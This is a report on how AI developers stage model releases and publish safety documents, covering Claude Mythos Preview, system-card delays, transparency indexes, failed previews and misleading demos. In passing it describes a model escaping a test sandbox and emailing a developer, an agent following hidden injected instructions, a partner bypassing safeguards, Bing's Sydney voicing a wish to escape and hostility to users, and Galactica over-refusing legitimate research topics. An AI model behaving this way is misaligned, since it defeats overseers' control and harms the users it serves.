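Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the most detailed public example of a company deciding between a preview and a full release. Early in training, the model seemed likely to be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

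During testing, the model found previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Both attackers and defenders could use this ability, so Anthropic decided to give the model only to partners that maintain important software. It announced this on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The partners' contracts allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

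Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that this decision to withhold general availability "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company based it mainly on the model's hacking ability.

The policy gave Anthropic no specific reason to withhold the model. In the card, Anthropic assessed it for catastrophic risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and automated research, but not from cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would remain low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model did not meet the threshold for automated research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

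The best-known decision to withhold a model from the public came from outside Anthropic's main safety framework, which would not have prevented a general release. Anthropic was willing to do more than its policy required, but a company under more commercial pressure could have made the opposite choice without breaking a similar policy. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both have thresholds for cyberattacks.

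When Anthropic released a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy did require it to publish an explanation of how the new model changed the analysis. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic included the explanation in the card. It therefore treated access for a few partners as a release for this purpose, and the card describes the model as "being released only to a small number of users". The July version of the policy refers to models that Anthropic "publicly" deploys, so the same preview might not trigger this duty today.

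Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The company said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing safeguards for later models. The card also covers everyday conversation, including tests on political bias and users' wellbeing, which Anthropic acknowledged were less relevant to a small group of security specialists.

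In its launch announcement, Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so many probably paid much less than the list price at first. Prices have since fallen by about two-thirds. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic charges from $8 for a million input tokens and from $40 for a million output tokens. Anthropic also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

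The public got similar ability through Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Fable 5 was open to the public by 12 June, less than ten weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. Most users therefore lose little by using Fable, unless they need help in the restricted areas.

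### Whether a limited preview is a safety measure or publicity

Anthropic presents the limits on Mythos as a safety measure that gave defenders a head start. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of its staged release of GPT-2, has argued more generally that releasing a system gradually gives researchers time to study possible harms. On this view, a preview is useful because the developer can still change its plans, which is much harder once everyone has the model.

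Critics argue that withholding a model is also a way of advertising it. When OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. If a company calls its model too dangerous to release, people are likely to conclude that it is very powerful, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it is.

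The Mythos card contains evidence for both views. Anthropic identified a specific danger, restricted what partners could do and gave up sales to the general public. But the card also has a long section of test scores and another of "particularly striking, revealing, amusing" outputs chosen from those that staff had seen. Those pages promoted a model that almost no reader could use. External testers, including government organisations, examined the model before the announcement, which makes the claims about its abilities more credible than those in an ordinary advertisement.

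A preview can protect people and promote the company at the same time, so the publicity alone doesn't show that the safety reason was false. A more useful question is what the delay achieved. A head start helps if partners fix serious flaws before attackers get a similar tool, and if the developer uses the time to build safeguards for the public version. Anthropic built such safeguards for Fable. The head start helps much less if a rival soon releases an equally capable model without such safeguards, or if unauthorised people get into the preview.

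## When safety documents appeared relative to first access

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI each let outsiders use an important new system weeks before publishing a system card for it. Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published cards on the first day of several major releases. xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, published its cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 after people had started using the models.

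A safety document's publication date shows whether users could read about a model's risks when they got access to it, but not whether the company had tested the model by then. Critics and Google disagreed over both questions in the best-documented case, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as a free "experimental" model. The company said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests. TIME reported that within days Google had extended access to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

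On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google used such releases to collect feedback and improve a model, and would publish a card at the production launch. In *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google also announced that it was moving the model into a paid public preview for developers, with higher usage limits, while keeping the free version open.

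Nolan and Kahn (2025) set out the critics' case in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in *Fortune* on 9 April. They compared the release with Google's promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit, and with a voluntary G7 code from October 2023 under which companies publicly report their systems' abilities and limitations. A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

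Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after it opened access to the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". He said the delay might mean that Google had not finished its safety tests, or that it had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users. Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model was available.

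On 28 April, 34 days after first access, Google added a 17-page document of specific test results. It mentioned outside testers for the first time but did not name them. A later update, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), reports that the model had not reached any of the ability levels at which Google expects a significant risk of severe harm. But it had reached the "alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the dangerous level as an early warning. Security teams would have had good reason to want this information in March. Google responded to the result by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

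The later versions show that the labels had little to do with the state of the model. Google released a new preview on 6 May and updated the card three days later. In June it released another, which it said would become the stable version in a couple of weeks. *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) announced general availability on 17 June, and *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) confirmed that Google had made "no changes" since the June preview. The public had therefore been using the finished model under a preview label. If Google had waited for the production launch to publish any card, as Doshi's explanation implied, users would have gone 84 days without one.

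The dispute revived on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and to name outside testers and give the dates of their work. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public release. The institute's tests therefore can't have influenced Google's decision to release it.

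PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of its Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating another Seoul commitment, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. The first accusation is weak, because a company can assess a model without publishing the results. The second is stronger. In April, Google did not answer *Fortune*'s direct questions about government testing, and by the end of June it still had not named the testers in its reports. Google's best defence is that its commitments set no deadline for publishing. Calling the model "experimental" is a much weaker defence, since almost anyone could use it.

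### Twelve releases compared

The table gives the gap between the day outsiders could first knowingly use a system and the date of the first document reporting safety tests.

| Release | First outside access | Label | First safety document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | None (open weights) | 17 September 2025 | 240 |
| OpenAI deep research | Early February 2025 | None | Late February 2025 | 22 |
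| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Experimental | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No system card | No end date |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | None | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Preview | Same day | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | None | Same day | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Preview | Same day | 0, or 7 if Deep Think already used it |
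| xAI Grok 4.20 | Mid-March 2026 or earlier | Beta | 7 April 2026 | About 21 or more |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (announced) | Gated research preview | Same day | 0 |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | None | 14 July 2026 | 6 |

Five of the seven releases from 2025 had no safety document on the first day, compared with two of the five from 2026. The list is too small to estimate a rate for the industry, and several releases are on it because people argued about them. Preview labels seem to explain little of the delay, since only one of the five late or missing documents in 2025, Google's, was for a system with such a label.

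OpenAI gave different reasons in its two cases. It said it had tested deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, before launch, but it published the results 22 days later. It declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", pointing out that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a published safety evaluation, so customers had no way to check whether the improvement had brought new risks. SB 53 would now make it harder to argue that GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model, because the law defines the term by the computing used to train a model, not by how the model compares with the developer's other models.

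The DeepSeek case has the longest gap between first access and a safety document. The Chinese company released R1's weights with a technical report on the model's training and performance. A separate safety evaluation came eight months later, in the supplement to a version of the report published in *Nature*. By then people had downloaded copies that DeepSeek could not change.

xAI launched Grok 4 with an hour-long demo. As Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported, the presenters did not mention that Grok had posted antisemitic messages the day before. A week later the model still had no system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, and ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called it the company's first model card.

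Even that date is somewhat uncertain, because TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had not yet published a safety report for Grok 4. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have put it online after the date printed on it. An archived copy of a web page is stronger evidence of when a document was published than the date on the document.

Google's practice changed within a year. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025 and published the model card the same day, according to Willison. Google no longer seems to treat the preview label as a reason to delay the card. OpenAI published its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex with the model, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic did the same for Mythos Preview.

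xAI had also managed a same-day card. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carries that model's launch date, 17 November. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared at least three weeks after the beta opened, and its results would have mattered to beta users. In chat, Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests. When it worked as an agent, it complied with 30% of the explicitly malicious tasks in one test, and attackers succeeded 33% of the time in another, in which they hid instructions in material the agent read. A business that connected the beta to its email in March could not have learned this from the card.

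Grok 4.5 is the clearest example of a model card published late since SB 53 took effect. SpaceXAI launched the model on 8 July 2026 with a chart showing it beating Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast criticised the company for providing no model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch.

If Grok 4.5 was a new frontier model under SB 53, and SpaceXAI had not published the required information elsewhere, the report was six days late. The company could not argue, as it could with Grok 4.20, that it was running a beta mainly to develop the model.

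The EU's required summaries of training data make some of these dates easier to establish, because providers must state when they placed the model on the market. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated for Grok 4.6, gives 12 August 2026 as both the market date and the date of the update. Many other summaries are missing. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an audit by the Dublin research group AIAL from when enforcement began in August 2026, found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family.

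The gap can also depend on where the user lives. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU relative to the United States, and 7% in the UK. A European who gets a model a month after Americans may find its card already online.

### Whether a late card means missing tests

Outsiders cannot easily distinguish between Bankston's two explanations for Google's delay. Google's April statement referred to "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which Google lists in the card separately from its tests for dangerous abilities. The statement left open whether Google had run the dangerous-ability tests before 25 March.

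Google also writes in the card that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Under Google's framework, if one model stays below an alert threshold, that is evidence that the next will stay below the danger level. So Google could have had a reason to think Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to open to users before it finished the new tests. This order of events is speculation, but Google could have settled the matter by publishing the dates of its tests.

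*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects such dates for other models from system cards and testers' reports. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results by 1 August, six days before the model and its system card were released. A company can publish a card late even if it tested the model on time. Grok 4.20's card was late, but xAI says outside evaluators had tested an early version for dangerous uses and deceptive behaviour.

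A developer can publish a safety document on time after a short test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent eight days testing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the table, a card based on eight days of outside testing would score the same zero as one based on three months.

A single gap can also hide how much of a card was available at first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card appeared 22 days after first access, but the first results from tests for specific dangerous abilities appeared after 34 days. The 34-day figure is more useful to someone who wants to know about the risk of cyberattacks, while the 22-day figure is enough for someone who wants to know the model's intended uses.

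Some cards are closer to marketing. SpaceXAI writes in its card for Grok 4.6 that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities and indicate where it is most useful. The card also covers safety tests, including tests for hacking and biological knowledge. But a company that sees a card mainly as a guide for customers has less reason to finish the safety sections before launch and may publish the benchmark scores first.

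### Models released without a name

The table leaves out any earlier period in which people used a model without knowing what it was. This happens on Arena and on API marketplaces, where programmers can call models from many companies through one account.

In early April 2025, the marketplace OpenRouter listed a free model called Quasar Alpha from an unnamed provider, with no safety document and a notice that the provider would log prompts and answers. After OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, OpenRouter identified Quasar Alpha as an early version of it. Programmers had therefore sent their code to the model for more than a week without knowing it was OpenAI's. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1.

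A model's codename on Arena sometimes becomes better known than its official name. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared there as "nano-banana" before its launch in August 2025, and people still call it Nano Banana.

Anonymity rules out an ordinary system card, but it has a legitimate purpose on a comparison site, where voters might favour a brand if they knew who developed the model. It is harder to justify on an API marketplace, where people may use the model for real work and send it confidential files. A site could still publish a notice that the unnamed developer has completed certain tests.

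Counting these listings as first access would lengthen some of the gaps in the table, possibly including the zero gaps of models with same-day cards. But outsiders can't make this correction consistently, because a developer may never reveal which product, if any, a codename belonged to.

### Transparency indexes

Researchers have also scored companies on how much they disclose, which gives a broader view than publication dates. The most detailed effort is the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which records whether a company has disclosed a particular fact. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing; the model itself and its release; and its use and effects afterwards.

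The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports. Six did not, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, so the researchers gathered that information themselves, using AI agents to help search. They then let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. DeepSeek and Alibaba published their models' weights but scored 32 and 26, so publishing weights did not mean disclosing much about how a company had made its model.

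Part of the fall comes from a harder test, which replaced many indicators in 2025 and required more useful disclosures for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% a year earlier to 30%. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Unlike the table, the index reflects what a company had disclosed by the time the researchers looked, so a card published six weeks late could count as much as one published at launch. A company could also publish every card on time and still score badly because it discloses nothing about its training data.

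The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. These grades partly depend on companies' political positions, since the indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and its record on AI safety regulation. A low grade therefore doesn't prove that a company publishes late or incomplete cards.

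xAI does poorly in both indexes, and the table's three clearly late cards for models released since mid-2025 are all its own. The evidence against it is fairly consistent, though each index also covers many subjects unrelated to timing.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, audited the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Only OpenAI's Sora models had cards with sections dedicated to child safety and child sexual abuse material. The paper warns that a missing document does not prove that safeguards are missing. Several widely used generators, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public card, so the gap between first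 access and card publication cannot yet be measured for them.

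## Limited releases that went wrong

A model card can only warn users about faults the developer already knows of. A limited preview offers some protection against unknown faults, because a small group encounters them first and the developer can fix them before public release. Four well-known cases show its limits. Meta's Galactica and Microsoft's Bing chat produced false or disturbing text. People outside the approved group got access to OpenAI's Sora and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

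Limiting access helped most with Bing, where Microsoft contained a fault before opening the system to everyone. It helped least with Mythos Preview, which outsiders reportedly began using the day Anthropic announced it. The labels seem to have made little difference in any of the four cases.

| System | Who was supposed to have access | Label | What went wrong | How fast the company acted | Did the limit or label reduce harm? |
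|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, November 2022 | Anyone | Demo | False and biased scientific text | Closed the demo after three days | No limit, and the label had no visible effect |
| Bing chat, February 2023 | More than a million people from a waiting list | Limited preview | Hostile and disturbing replies, mostly in long chats | Capped the length of chats after ten days, but had missed a complaint from November | The limit did, in part |
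| Sora, November 2024 | Hundreds of artists | Research preview | Some of the artists shared their access with the public | Closed all early access after three hours | The limit failed, but OpenAI could switch the tool off |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | Gated research preview | Outsiders used the model without permission | Was investigating about two weeks later | The limit failed, with no known harm |

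### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a language model trained on scientific material that included 48 million papers, and opened a website where anyone could use it. Meta called the website a demo, but it was a public preview because visitors chose their own inputs. AIPressRoom's *What Meta learned from Galactica* lists the abilities Meta advertised, including summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopedia articles.

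Within hours, scientists were posting Galactica's false and biased answers on social media, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. Semafor later reported that the model's output included a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Its filters also blocked legitimate research topics. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reported that Galactica would not write about racism or AIDS.

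Meta closed the Galactica demo after three days and said it had "paused" it. This affected only the website. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, pointed out that the model's code was still available to anyone. The damage seems to have been small. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* describes a controversy about the model's potential to generate misleading articles, rather than about articles that had already misled someone.

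Meta's publicity invited visitors to use Galactica for the tasks at which it failed, although they might have taken the word "demo" as a warning not to rely on its answers. Two weeks later OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a "research preview". ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI kept it online. The outcomes may have differed because Meta had promised a tool for science, where an invented reference is a serious fault, while OpenAI had promised much less.

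Meta has since adopted a safety framework, but it deals with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it probably would not have stopped Galactica's release.

### Bing chat

Microsoft launched a chat feature for its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, using several technologies, including OpenAI's GPT-4. It called this a limited preview and admitted people from a waiting list. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) presents the list as a safety measure that let the company discover misuse and other problems "before broader release".

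The new Bing preview was limited more in how people got access than in how many had it. Two weeks after the launch, Microsoft had admitted more than one million people in 169 countries, according to *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (Microsoft, 2023). Glasswing, by contrast, began with a few dozen organisations at most.

The best-known failure was a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*. The chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that his marriage was unhappy. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page, and Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public (Mollman 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

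In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week, Microsoft had already traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested two causes: a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft announced in another post with the same title that it was capping chats at five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. The session limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen problems. The company said about 1% of chats had run to 50 messages or more. It began loosening the caps within days, first to six turns per session, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported.

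Bing chat is also good evidence for limited previews, because early users exposed a fault and Microsoft contained it before wider release. When Microsoft dropped the waiting list in May and renamed the service an "open preview", Bing as a whole had more than 100 million daily users, and people had held over half a billion chats. If 1% of those chats had been very long, about five million would have been of the kind that went wrong.

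Microsoft had limited the fault without curing it, and in April it was still evaluating other approaches. The cap also ended long chats that people enjoyed, including some that had lasted two hours. A million people is a very large test group for finding out that a chatbot can turn hostile, especially if a smaller group had already found the problem.

### The warnings before Bing's launch

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had also tested the chatbot outside the lab, starting in India in late 2020 with a chat feature codenamed Sydney that used earlier models.

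On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had responded to a threat to report it by calling Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resembled what Roose and others saw in February. Another user wrote that the bot needed to be removed or completely fixed. The Microsoft representative who answered did not seem to know which product the complaint was about.

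Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, at first said Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later acknowledged the team had missed some cases. The Indian test revealed the fault while relatively few people were using the system, but nobody passed the complaint to the engineers. When complaints go unread, a preview exposes its users to risk without making later users safer.

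Microsoft may have received a second warning. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cautioned the company about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies if it built an early version of the model into Bing.

The two companies also had a body whose purpose was to catch such problems. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most capable models before their "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft says that the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Whether it approved every test of GPT-4 is disputed. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some of the company's staff thought Bing had received an updated GPT-4 before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied it at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t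 the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

A later account by the journalist Keach Hagey, drawing on insiders, supports part of the accusation. As *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors. Altman had also told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

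These accounts are compatible if the safety board reviewed GPT-4 before its public release but not before the Indian test. But the missing approval may not explain Gupta's experience. Microsoft attributed the Indian chatbot to earlier models, so Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4.

If Hagey's account is right, the test is an early example of the problem with the word "deployment". The safety board was supposed to review first releases and downstream deployments, and a trial with ordinary users in one country might not have seemed like either. Someone at Microsoft may have thought the trial was still development. Or people may have known the review applied and skipped it, which clearer wording would not have prevented.

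Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes the company's later practice. Teams must identify and measure a generative product's risks before deployment, and for high-risk products, the people who attack the system to find its weaknesses must be independent of the team building it. Microsoft releases a product to a limited number of users first, then expands the release in phases. It also collects user feedback and builds in ways to withdraw an application that misbehaves. These measures address most of what went wrong in 2022 and 2023, but the report is the company's own account and does not show whether a complaint like Gupta's would now reach an engineer.

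### Sora

OpenAI gave several hundred artists free early access to Sora, its video generator, in what it called a "research preview". On 26 November 2024, a group of them made their access public on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so that anyone could make videos with Sora. Fortune (2024) reported that they were protesting against what they considered exploitation.

In their open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the artists complained that OpenAI, a company worth $150 billion, was relying on hundreds of unpaid artists to find bugs and give feedback, while only a chosen few would have their films screened. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They described the programme as "less about creative expression" than about publicity, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*.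 They said they were not against AI as a tool for art.

OpenAI closed the early-access programme for every artist within three hours of the leak. A spokesperson said Sora was "still in research preview" and that the company was working to balance creativity with safety measures, according to C21Media. OpenAI opened Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December, less than two weeks after the leak.

The label "research preview" contributed to the dispute because it suggests that participants are helping with research, while these participants concluded that they were unpaid testers in an advertising campaign. A company relies on its early users not to share their access, and people who feel cheated have less reason to comply. The group's members wanted attention rather than a way to do harm, so vetting partners for malicious intent would not have caught them.

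OpenAI limited the damage because Sora ran on its own servers. The leak was also easy to detect, since the artists announced it themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The first of two leaks affecting Claude Mythos Preview revealed information but gave nobody outside Anthropic access to a model. At the end of March 2026, an article in *Fortune* revealed that Anthropic was developing a powerful new family of models called Mythos (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*). For a week or more, the public had no system card to check the article against. Anthropic released the card on 7 April, when it announced the model and its decision to restrict access.

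In the second leak, a small group used the model itself, Mythos Preview, without permission on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They got in through an outside supplier's systems, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. On 23 April Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had been using the model ever since and still had access. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

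Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had found no evidence that the intruders had affected its core systems. It is unclear when Anthropic first learned of the access, so its reaction time can't be compared fairly with OpenAI's three hours.

This is the most worrying of the four cases, even though nobody appears to have been harmed. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws, and the limit on access was the main protection. Forrest notes that in one of Anthropic's tests, researchers asked the model to try to escape from a closed environment, and it succeeded and then emailed one of its developers. The limit failed to keep outsiders out, so if they did no damage, it was because of what they chose to do with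 the model.

Sora's leak was public immediately, but the people who got into Mythos Preview had good reason to hide it. A developer that relies on restricted access therefore needs to be able to detect unauthorised use without relying on others to report it. It also has to control access for more people than its listed partners, because suppliers and contractors may have access too. That becomes harder as a preview grows, as Project Glasswing did.

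A limited preview also can't test safeguards that it doesn't include. Fable 5, the public version, had new protections that blocked certain requests or passed them to an older model. A partner reportedly bypassed these protections in June, shortly before the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Organisations that used Mythos Preview in the spring could not have found this weakness, because the preview lacked the new protections.

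### Why these cases give no failure rate

Four failures don't show that limited previews fail often. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many previews there have been and how many went wrong, and no complete count of either exists.

Successful previews are missing from the record because they aren't newsworthy. Reporters have little reason to cover a company that lets 50 customers try a model for a month, fixes two bugs and launches on schedule. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports, so it overrepresents dramatic failures at famous companies. Anyone who judged previews from such a record would overestimate their danger.

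But many failures are missing too. Gupta's complaint was public for almost three months before Ben Schmidt, a data specialist, drew attention to it, and he did so only after Roose's conversation had made Sydney famous. Without that conversation, people might have assumed the Indian test had gone well, as Parakhin believed. A news report revealed that outsiders had used Mythos Preview, and others may have entered other previews without anyone finding out. The missing failures make previews look safer than they are, and there is no way to tell whether they outweigh the missing successes.

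Company figures don't fill the gap. Microsoft reported that 71% of Bing's testers gave a "thumbs up", but they were rating its search answers, not the chats that had gone wrong. A legal duty to report would help more. Tesla's 2023 recall of its Full Self-Driving Beta, for example, left an official record because US car-safety law requires one.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how a limited preview compares with releasing the same system to everyone at once, which is the most useful comparison. A rough version is possible for Bing, because about a million people had access in the first two weeks and Microsoft shortened the chats before opening them to the search engine's 100 million daily users. For Mythos Preview, the comparison depends on what attackers would have done with a public version, which can't be learned from incident reports.

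## Demos and announcements that misdescribed the product

A company can mislead people about an AI system without letting them use it. Tesla and Google promoted videos that made their systems look more capable or faster than they were. Apple advertised Siri features that it had not finished. OpenAI and Meta announced test scores for model versions that differed from the ones they released.

Laws against deceptive advertising and securities fraud apply whether or not a company has deployed anything, so the meaning of "deployment" matters much less here. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, while OpenAI and Meta seem to have faced no legal action over their scores. No court appears to have ruled that any of the five companies broke the law with this material.

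| Case | How the showing differed from the product | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla self-driving video, October 2016 | Staged to show abilities the system lacked | Became evidence in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, which Tesla settled |
| Google Gemini video, December 2023 | Edited to shorten delays and answers | An advertising body closed its inquiry after Google unlisted the video |
| Apple's Siri advertising, 2024 | Showed features that were not ready | $250 million consumer settlement, plus a shareholder lawsuit |
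| OpenAI's o3 scores, December 2024 | Came from a different model with more computing power | None known |
| Meta's Llama 4 score, April 2025 | Came from a version customised for chat | None known, though Arena changed its rules |

### Staged and edited videos

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars apparently driving itself. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the car was not using technology Tesla had deployed, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. The video showed the car stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one, which the system could not do.

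Tesla engineer Elluswamy said the company's 2016 self-driving video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", as quoted in Xural's *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies*. Drivers reportedly had to take control during filming. Musk had told staff that the publicity would present a future ability, but The Drive points out that the video's opening text described Autopilot only in the present tense. Viewers therefore had no reason to think the video showed a future ability.

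Elluswamy was testifying in a lawsuit by the family of Walter Huang, who died when his Tesla crashed in California in 2018. The family alleged that the technology was fundamentally unsafe. The video was only part of the background and would have been hard to link to the crash. According to Fortune (2023), federal investigators said the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel at impact, and phone data suggested he might have been playing a game. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, so no court decided whether the video had misled anyone.

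Google's December 2023 video introducing its Gemini model was closer to the truth. It appeared to show a person talking to Gemini while drawing pictures, making gestures and performing a sleight-of-hand trick. Gemini seemed to process live video and respond immediately. In a separate blog post, Google explained that it had given the model still images and written prompts.

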